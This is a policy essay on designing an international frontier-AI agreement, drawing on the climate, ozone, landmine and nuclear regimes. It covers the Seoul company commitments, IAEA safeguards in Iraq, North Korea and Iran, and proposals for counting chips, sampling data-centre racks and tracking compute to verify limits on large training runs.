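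The Senate approved the UNFCCC in 1992 by 92 votes to 0, but one president is now withdrawing the United States on his own authority, even though American lawyers used to regard Senate approval as the way to make a commitment last. Whether a later president could rejoin without another Senate vote is disputed. An AI treaty would face the same problem. Its designers could bar withdrawal during the first few years, as the Paris Agreement did, but that might deter the United States from joining. They could also require a departing state to accept checks until its notice period ends, so that other members at least learn what it is preparing to do.

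### The Seoul commitments

AI already has a version of pledge and review, in which companies make the pledges. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before and during training and before release;
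- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards;
- refuse to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds;
- publish a safety framework explaining all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The last promise is the easiest to check. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. That is 60% of the signatories, but they include most of the leading American developers, so they account for a much larger share of frontier development.

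Companies can publish a framework without following it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document for it until several weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was meeting them. No official body was responsible for deciding who was right. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. This is understandable, since OpenAI's own restraint would then protect nobody, but it weakens the commitment by making it depend on the least careful competitor.

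Outsiders cannot yet tell whether a company has kept the third promise, to stop if it cannot control the risks, because the company both sets the thresholds and runs the tests.

METR compares the frameworks, campaigners keep scorecards, and journalists notice missed deadlines, but they all do this voluntarily. The closest thing to an official process covers a different set of promises, the code of conduct that the G7 agreed on in 2023. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) describes the OECD's early work on a way to monitor the code. Since 2025, companies that choose to take part have answered a common questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers.

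At the Seoul summit, twenty-seven countries and the EU, but not China, said they would work towards shared risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit, which did not adopt any.

Unlike the Paris Agreement, the Seoul commitments have no common reporting format, no expert review, no second round of pledges and no expectation that each pledge will go further than the last. A company can in effect leave without notice by rewriting its framework. The missing features could all be added easily. For example, the national testing institutes could review the frameworks every year and publish their findings in one format. The Paris record suggests that this would produce good information but restrain companies only modestly.

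### Starting with a framework

States that cannot agree on limits can begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and creates regular meetings, and leave the specific rules to later protocols. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added them only 30 months later. The UNFCCC of 1992 was the framework for the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

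The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but exempts activities that protect national security, so it does little to address rivalry between states. A wider convention would let governments start with definitions, reporting and a secretariat while they argue about limits, but they might never get any further. Progress would depend heavily on whether the first treaty sets rules for making later decisions. The UNFCCC's parties have never agreed on a voting rule, partly because oil exporters objected, so by default they need consensus or something close to it.

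Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, show how requiring consensus can stall a framework. The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the convention has five protocols, each for a category of weapon such as blinding lasers. The newest protocol dates from 2003.

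The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then set up a formal group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be binding. A United Nations transcript from September 2026 records that the group had reached consensus on those elements.

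Support for going further was broad. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject at the UN on 29 October. But the convention's conference in November required consensus among 128 parties. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

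On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the conference settled on a compromise, described in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss presidency called this "a significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable.

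The majority could leave the talks and write its own treaty. Governments did this with landmines after the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced only weak limits in 1996. Canada invited willing states to Ottawa that year, and they signed a complete ban 14 months later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and five of Russia's neighbours withdrew between December 2025 and February 2026. Such a treaty can still change what its members do, but it would be less useful for frontier AI because the states most likely to stay out are the ones whose participation matters most.

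### Rules that age

The UN Panel puts the doubling time for AI tasks at four to seven months, so a rule can fall behind before it takes effect. Dividing the number of months between a rule's adoption and its entry into force by seven and by four gives low and high estimates of how many doublings would occur in that period.

| Rule | Months from adoption to force | Doublings at the UN Panel's rate |
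|---|---|---|
| Kyoto's second targets, 2012 | 97 | 14–24 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 86 | 12–21 |
| WTO fishing subsidies agreement, 2022 | 39 | 6–10 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 11 | About 2 |
| Montreal adjustment, 1990 | 8 | 1–2 |

Suppose the best system can do a one-hour task when governments adopt a rule. If the rule took about seven years to enter into force, as the Kyoto Protocol did, task length could double 12 times, to about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. On the Paris Agreement's timetable, it would reach three to seven hours. Nobody knows whether the trend will last seven years, but a rule designed for the systems that existed when it was adopted would probably be useless long before a Kyoto-style process brought it into force.

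These figures also leave out the negotiations. Governments began work on what became the Paris Agreement in December 2011, so the full process took 59 months, or 8 to 15 doublings. The eleven months from adoption to entry into force were fast only because the hard bargaining was over and the agreement set no binding targets.

Some rules stay relevant much longer than others. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would make as much sense after AI had become far more capable. The ban on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995 before any army had used them in war, has needed no revision. Compute thresholds, lists of required tests and definitions of a dangerous capability soon go out of date. A treaty could therefore put its lasting obligations in the main text, which states ratify once, and its technical limits in an annex that they can change quickly.

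At least three designs could keep such an annex current, and each limits a state's power to refuse changes. A Montreal-style adjustment binds even the states that voted against it. Under the main convention on safety at sea, a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's merchant shipping, object. An individual state can opt out, which preserves its consent but allows gaps in coverage. Governments can also delegate the decision, as in the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can change that number unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months.

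Majority voting is the hardest of these to transfer to AI. Montreal's original rule required the support of two thirds of the parties, representing at least half of world consumption of the chemicals. If an AI treaty used computing power instead of consumption, the United States, which has 75% of the power in the largest known clusters, could block any change, while the other parties could outvote China, which has 15%. China's agreement would be necessary only if the required share were above 85%. China would be unlikely to join under the 50% threshold, and a threshold above 85% would give both countries a veto. A fast procedure could still spare them from waiting for a hundred other ratifications, but only after the two had agreed on the change.

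Those other states would have to accept in advance that limits might tighten without their consent. Many would want something in return, and some have constitutions that make the promise difficult. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that decisions by the Montreal parties about exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce. The judges worried that an international meeting would otherwise be legislating for the United States. Congress had already partly solved this problem in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which required the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the domestic phase-out whenever the Montreal Protocol's timetable became faster.

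## Inspection and accounting for dangerous inputs

Any limit on frontier AI would need verification. The nuclear regime, which has the most experience with verification, focuses on the inputs to a weapon. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make, so the IAEA mainly tracks these materials rather than weapon designs. Researchers who want an "IAEA for AI" usually propose similar tracking for the chips that train frontier models.

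### How nuclear safeguards work

Every NPT member other than the five recognised nuclear powers has to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The work follows a cycle:

1. The state declares its material and facilities and hands over the design of each facility. Inspectors walk through the building to check that it matches the drawings.
2. The operator of each facility records everything that comes in, goes out or changes form. The state collects these accounts and reports them to the IAEA.
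3. Inspectors compare the reports with the operator's records, count the containers, and weigh or measure a sample of them.
4. They seal containers and install cameras, so that they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit.
5. They compare what they found with what the state declared, and the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state every year.

The comparison depends on a piece of bookkeeping called the material balance:

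material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 310 kg and ends with 108 kg. That leaves 120 + 300 − 310 − 108 = 2 kg unaccounted for. Such a gap can arise without theft, because plutonium collects in pipes and filters and every measurement has some error. Inspectors have to judge whether residue and measurement error can explain the gap, and whether it is large enough to matter.

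The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also sets goals for how soon inspectors should notice if that much goes missing, based on how long the material would take to turn into a weapon. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

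This method works less well at very large plants. Japan's Rokkasho plant has a design capacity of about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors there have to rely heavily on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

Measurement has exposed at least one false declaration. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors took samples, and the mix of isotopes pointed to at least three occasions, so the country probably had more plutonium than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT, though it suspended the notice three months later. The inspectors found the discrepancy within a year of their first visit but could not make the government explain it.

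### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and inspectors who visited its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Its teams discovered a secret weapons programme that employed thousands of people. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, including one the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near the ones inspectors visited.

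Iraq's declared accounts had balanced, but they were incomplete. The IAEA had a legal right to ask for special inspections at undeclared sites, but in practice its inspectors checked only what states declared. Iraq also showed why the timeliness goals matter. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash effort to make one bomb from safeguarded enriched reactor fuel, hoping to finish before anyone could stop it, but the Gulf War ended the attempt.

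In their history of safeguards, Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat the years before 1991 as a separate stage. The main reform that followed was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it also declares its uranium mines, its research on nuclear fuel, its factories for centrifuge parts, its trade in specialised equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can wipe surfaces with a cloth and send it to a laboratory, where analysts can find particles of enriched uranium years after the work that produced them.

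The protocol is voluntary, which affects what the IAEA can conclude. In the early 2020s, according to Hiroshima for Peace, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use. In another 60, it was still checking for anything undeclared. For 45 countries without the protocol, it could vouch only for the material they had declared.

The nuclear powers accept much less inspection. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions for China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States cover only "selected facilities", under agreements these states offered voluntarily. China and the United States, the two countries an AI agency would most need to inspect, are therefore among those with the least experience of full IAEA safeguards.

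### What happened to inspection in Iran

Iran's case shows that inspectors can learn a great deal about a nuclear programme and then quickly lose that knowledge. Iran's secret enrichment work came to light in the early 2000s. Under a deal that took effect in 2016, it accepted extensive inspections and limits on its programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*).

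In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. It also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to send the IAEA the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The older version required the design only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive.

Inspectors nevertheless knew a great deal about Iran's declared stock. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% in June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The full stock contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235. If Iran enriched the stock further, it would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the IAEA's yardstick, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

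On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated over undeclared material and activities. The case began with uranium traces that inspectors found at undeclared sites, using tools the agency had developed after Iraq. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, the inspectors left, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law.

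Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how inspections could resume. Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board passed another resolution against Iran. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped the remaining visits. Inspectors returned in June, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power station.

On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Iran's foreign ministry denied any breach and blamed the attacks for the loss of access, as Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports. Before the vote, Britain, France, Germany and the United States had argued that no technical or safety reason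 prevented the inspectors from returning, in a joint statement published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

Both positions have some merit. The attacks of June 2025 left 13 of Iran's declared facilities untouched, so damage can't explain why inspectors have been kept out of nearly all of them. But inspectors were still working in Iran when the bombing began, and one of the countries that bombed Iran is among those demanding their return. A government considering an AI agreement may also notice that Israel and the United States bombed sites that Iran had declared.

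As of November 2026, Bushehr was still the only place in Iran that IAEA inspectors had visited in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors had not seen Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for seventeen months, although the timeliness goal for that material is one month.

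### An account for chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the most direct attempt to draw lessons for AI from this history. Baker studied over 50 years of inspection under more than a dozen nuclear agreements. He considers only rules on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because these look easiest to check. He is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed. The preparation is substantial. Engineers would have to develop ways of checking hardware without exposing secrets, and governments would have to start with an incomplete system that they could quickly extend if they later wanted to.

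In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and, like the IAEA, promote access to the technology. He compares a training run to uranium enrichment because both need many scarce machines and a lot of electricity, and outsiders can monitor both while they are under way. Inspections of data centres come last in his plan, after joint testing, agreed standards and remote monitoring. He points out that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency's founding.

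The nuclear cycle carries over to AI roughly as follows.

| Step | Nuclear material | Frontier AI | State of the AI version in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | Material, facilities, designs | Large data centres, chips, planned large training runs | No international registry |
| Keep accounts | Kilograms | Chips, and the hours each chip works | Operators have records but no shared format |
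| Measure | Weighing, radiation detectors, laboratory tests | Counting chips, repeating a sample of declared jobs | Inspectors could count now; no two rivals have tried the rest |
| Seal and watch | Seals, cameras | Seals, cameras, security features inside chips | Seals and cameras exist; suitable chip features mostly don't |
| Look for what is missing | Particle samples, satellites | Suppliers' records, satellites, whistleblowers | Intelligence agencies do some of this, but no inspectorate does |

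Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can count them exactly and each can carry a unique identifier. Inspectors who expect 32,000 chips and find 31,990 know that ten are missing, whereas a small shortfall in plutonium could be a measurement error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in.

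But counting chips does not show how they are being used. The same chip can answer customers' questions and later train a forbidden model, so an AI agency would also need to account for computing time. Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold that Belfield says governments have used to decide which models need extra scrutiny. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second in training. The banned run would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips for three months. This much computing would be the AI equivalent of a significant quantity, and inspectors would need to detect a violation well before the three months were over.

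A data centre with 32,000 chips has about 23 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its operator can account for 21 million, the missing 2 million are probably maintenance and idle time, and they equal 3% of what the banned run would need. If 10 million were missing, inspectors would want an explanation.

### What inspectors could check without seeing the weights

Operators will not show foreign inspectors a frontier model's weights, but several proposed checks do not require it:

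- **Idle chips.** An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips that the operator has reported as idle. A chip that is busy with something else answers late, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work.
- **Location.** The time a chip takes to answer a signal limits how far away it can be, so a chip that has moved to another continent gives itself away.
- **Connections.** Training a large model requires very fast links among thousands of chips, while running a finished model needs less. Inspectors could therefore limit the speed of the links at a site that is supposed to do no training.
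- **Repeated jobs.** A computer that both sides trust repeats a randomly chosen part of a declared job, and inspectors see only whether the result matches.
- **The building.** Inspectors compare the data centre with its plans, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

Belfield describes the first two, and the limits on connections and the repeated jobs appear in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would also let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The check on buildings comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), which describes six layers of verification. One layer consists of security features in the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three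 depend on people, through methods such as whistleblower protection. The layers are largely independent, so one can fail without disabling the others.

Much of this equipment either does not exist yet or is untested against a determined opponent. Methods that depend on people and paperwork are the most mature, but they are also the easiest for a closed political system to obstruct. For example, an official who reports her own government's secret training run needs somewhere safe to go.

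Under the draft treaty, if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors verify that they stay off. This is technically simple but commercially very expensive, because the same chips serve paying customers. Governments that want to avoid such a choice in a crisis have a good reason to fund research into the missing verification technology now.

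Even with a perfect account of computing time, inspectors would know only how much training had taken place. They would still need tests like those the national institutes run to find out whether the resulting model was dangerous.

### How many racks to inspect

Inspectors don't have time to check everything, so the IAEA picks items at random. It chooses a sample size that gives a set chance of finding at least one faulty item if the faulty items together add up to a significant quantity. The same calculation works for racks, the cabinets that hold the chips in a data centre.

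Suppose *r* of a data centre's *N* racks are running something undeclared, and inspectors check *n* racks at random. Any one of the undeclared racks escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and all of them escape with probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*. If the inspectors are willing to accept a chance β of missing the violation, they can set this expression equal to β and solve for *n*:

n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

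With 1,000 racks, 20 of them undeclared, and an accepted 10% chance of missing all 20, β^(1/r) is 0.1^(1/20), or about 0.891. The inspectors have to check 1,000 × (1 − 0.891), or about 109 racks. The formula is an approximation, as Krieger and Burr explain for the nuclear case in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, but it comes close to the exact answer, which is 108 here.

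Nine tenths of the racks can therefore stay closed, which matters to a company worried about its secrets. A large training run lasts months, so inspectors can also spread their checks over several visits. If they checked a fresh sample of 55 racks on each of three monthly visits, the chance of missing the same 20 racks every time would be under 4%, and inspectors would often find them by the second visit.

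The result depends on two less secure assumptions: that undeclared racks make up a reasonable share of the total, and that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one. If the same 20 undeclared racks were among 10,000, inspectors would have to check almost 1,100. If their test worked only half the time, they would have to check 218 racks instead of 109. Inspectors can usually use a detector to confirm that a uranium container holds the declared amount, but a chip running a forbidden job looks like any other chip. Belfield suggests that inspectors could open randomly chosen racks only to check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. His aim is to protect trade secrets, but inspectors would also no longer need to identify forbidden jobs by looking at chips.

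### Where chips differ from uranium

The nuclear analogy is weakest for undeclared facilities, the problem that Iraq exposed. Enriched uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later. Chips emit no radiation and leave no such trace, so AI inspectors would have no equivalent of the technique that most helped nuclear inspectors find undeclared work.

Defenders of the analogy reply that frontier training is conspicuous in other ways. Belfield expected in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Baker and colleagues add that satellites could help find hidden data centres, particularly by using infrared cameras to detect their heat.

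The supply chain for AI chips is also unusually narrow. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three for many steps in making AI chips. He thinks a useful registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres later.

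This reply is strong for chips that those companies make from now on. It is weaker for the millions already sold, whose whereabouts inspectors would have to reconstruct. Nuclear inspectors had a similar task in South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons and joined the NPT in 1991, and they had to work through many years of operating records to check its declaration. The reply is weakest for chips that Chinese companies design and make at home, since those never appear in an American or Taiwanese company's records. A registry that covered them would need China to keep matching records and let others check them. Belfield himself thought that an agency of American allies, without China, was more likely. Such an agency could reassure the allies about one another, but it would not address the rivalry with China that makes inspection necessary.

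Model weights are also hard to account for because they can be copied. Removing 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves an 8 kg gap in the material balance, but copying a model leaves the original in place and no gap in the accounts. Inspection can therefore cover the making of a model but not its spread, so data centre security matters too. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs.

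The biggest problem over time is that models need less and less compute to reach the same performance. Estimates cited by Ho and colleagues suggest that the compute needed drops tenfold every two years. If so, a fixed threshold would soon let dangerous models through. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. This would keep the rule up to date, but inspectors would have to detect smaller and smaller violations.

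At 32 chips to a rack, the run of 10^26 calculations needs all 1,000 racks for three months, so a working test on any one of them would reveal it. The table uses the sampling formula to show how quickly the work would grow as the same capability takes less computation, if inspectors still want a 90% chance of finding the run.

| Years after the agreement | Racks needed for the same capability | Racks to inspect out of 1,000 |
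|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 23 |
| 4 | 10 | 206 |
| 6 | 1 | 900 |

The table covers one data centre. After six years, a single rack anywhere would be enough for the same capability and would use no more electricity than many ordinary commercial buildings, so inspection of this kind can't contain a capability indefinitely.

Inspecting and accounting for compute looks much better suited to limiting the frontier than to containing older capabilities. The compute behind the leading models has grown about 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues, so the most capable systems have needed ever larger and more visible sites, even as older capabilities became cheap. An agreement that slowed the frontier would give governments a few years to prepare for a capability before it spread. Belfield accepts that his case would be much weaker if progress stopped depending on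 scale, and governments would be wise to include a way to detect this in any agreement.

Companies own many nuclear power stations, so private ownership of AI facilities is less of an obstacle to inspection than critics suggest. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, which then require operators to account for their nuclear material and admit inspectors. Companies can still resist, as American drug companies did in the 1990s when they lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets. AI companies have at least as much to protect, and many more governments want to steal it.

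### Oversight at home

Each state's own authorities compile its nuclear accounts, and the IAEA checks them. A state with safeguards on all its nuclear material has to maintain a national system for this accounting. An AI agency would similarly depend on governments knowing which large data centres they had, how many chips were in them and who was planning a large training run.

Belfield begins with this domestic layer. Companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, report on their security and large data centres, and share the results of safety tests. Over time, the government might require its approval before training. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, an American executive order already required some of this reporting. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending reporting requirements that the plan had assumed would remain in the country with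 most of the world's frontier compute.

The nearest current US equivalent is a framework for government access to models before release. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Also in June, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

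The episode settled one doubt about inspection. Washington can evidently make a leading developer comply at short notice. But the framework would be a poor basis for international checks. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about how it works, and other states can't rely on a procedure they know nothing about. The framework also applies to finished models. The IAEA used to ask for a plant's design 180 days before nuclear material arrived, found that this was too late, and now asks when a state decides to build. Access 30 days before a model's release comes even later in the process, after training is over and the weights exist. A company could also use a powerful model internally for months before planning any release.

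Since 2023, China has required companies to register public generative AI services and assess their security, and much of the assessment concerns political content. This process gives officials a list of products but little information about training or chips that a foreign inspector could use.

Both governments could start filling these gaps without a treaty. Each could require its own companies to report their chips, large data centres and planned training runs, and the two could agree on a common reporting format before agreeing to exchange any data. This would be the kind of incomplete system Baker recommends. It would be useful for domestic regulation even without foreign inspections, and any future inspectors would need it to have accounts to check.

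## Access in return for restraint

Few governments will open their data centres to foreign inspectors, or pass laws requiring accounts that inspectors can check, unless they get something in return. Countries without a frontier developer have the least reason to agree, because they would bear some of the burden of rules that others wrote. The nuclear, ozone, climate and trade regimes each offered countries in a similar position something in return for taking part.

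| Regime | What the joining states promised | What the others offered | What they delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (NPT, 1968) | No nuclear weapons, and safeguards | Peaceful nuclear technology | Reactors, mostly on commercial terms, and a small aid programme |
| Ozone (Montreal Protocol, 1987 and 1990) | An end to the listed chemicals | Ten more years, and the extra cost of switching | More than $4 billion since 1991 |
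| Climate (pledges of 2009 and 2024) | Emissions plans that they set themselves | $100 billion a year by 2020, then $300 billion a year by 2035 | The first target, two years late |
| Trade (WTO, 1995) | Most of the common rules | Longer deadlines, lighter duties, technical help | The deadlines, and as much help as donors would fund |

### Peaceful technology for renouncing weapons

In a December 1953 speech to the UN called "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful American nuclear technology with countries that accepted international oversight. According to a history by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, he gave up military secrecy around atomic energy because of Soviet progress on weapons and commercial competition from Britain and Canada. Roehrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, adds that governments proposing rules for a technology are also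 claiming to lead it.

The United States first offered research reactors to other countries at a 1955 conference in Geneva, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). It gave some buyers grants of $350,000. Article IV of the NPT later turned the policy into a legal promise. It recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits every party to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and materials (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

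Article IV sets no amount, so aid depends on what states choose to give. The IAEA runs the main programme, which trains people and supplies equipment for uses such as cancer treatment and farming. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) puts the programme's resources that year at €135 million, up from €79 million in 2015. That averages less than €1 million for each of the roughly 150 recipient countries. Funding has at least been reliable, as members have paid over 92% of the target for the programme's main fund every year since 2015, even though 50 of the 177 members paid nothing in 2024. The United States and China together are responsible for about 40% of the target.

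### Whether sharing reactors spread the bomb

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, gave critics of Atoms for Peace a strong example. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

Statistical studies disagree on how typical this was. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the odds. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) found a similar link for the IAEA's own aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining to the handling of spent fuel.

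In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) looked at nuclear power stations and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.20% for other countries. But countries with reactors were also richer and more industrial, and no clear effect remained once Miller allowed for that. Power programmes also did little to help countries finish a bomb. Four of the nine countries that pursued weapons alongside a power programme got them, as did three of the eight that pursued them without a power programme. Miller acknowledges that these tests could miss a moderate effect because weapons programmes are so rare.

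Miller suggests two reasons why nuclear power stations might keep a country from building nuclear weapons. They attract foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies, so a secret weapons programme is easier to notice. They also give the country something to lose. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most relied on imports that sanctions could stop. Hymans (2011) argues that civilian aid can even set back a developing country's weapons capacity, because it empowers scientists who may then take their skills elsewhere.

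These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things. Fuhrmann included agreements on training and research reactors, and more than twenty countries in his data signed an agreement on nuclear power but never started building a power station. A country keeps the knowledge it gains from training, while a power station needs new fuel for decades. Training probably spread some weapons capability, and dependence on foreign fuel probably discouraged countries from using it. States that already wanted a bomb may also have sought out the training, which would make aid look more dangerous than it was.

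Some of the nuclear material that suppliers handed over took decades to recover. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights work to convert research reactors*, governments have removed almost 3,500 kg of highly enriched uranium from research reactor sites with the IAEA's support. Highly enriched uranium is at least one-fifth uranium-235, so by the agency's measure this was enough for at least 28 bombs.

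AI suppliers face a similar choice about what to share. They can cut off computing time or access to a model on their own servers, much as nuclear suppliers can stop deliveries of reactor fuel, but they can't take back a copy of a model's weights once they have shared it.

### Why Montreal's bargain held and climate finance bred distrust

The Montreal Protocol at first offered developing countries little more than extra time to comply. Those that used less than 0.3 kg of the main listed chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India, which expected their use to grow quickly, stayed out and asked for money.

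The parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund in London in 1990, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries then phased out the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2010, as the treaty required. Donors agreed on $965 million for the fund for 2024 to 2026.

The fund pays the agreed extra cost of switching, project by project. For example, a refrigerator factory can claim the cost of converting its production line, but not of building a bigger one. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority of each group. The amended treaty also says that developing countries' capacity to meet their obligations will depend on the money and technology they receive, which would have given them a strong excuse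 to stop complying if rich countries had stopped paying.

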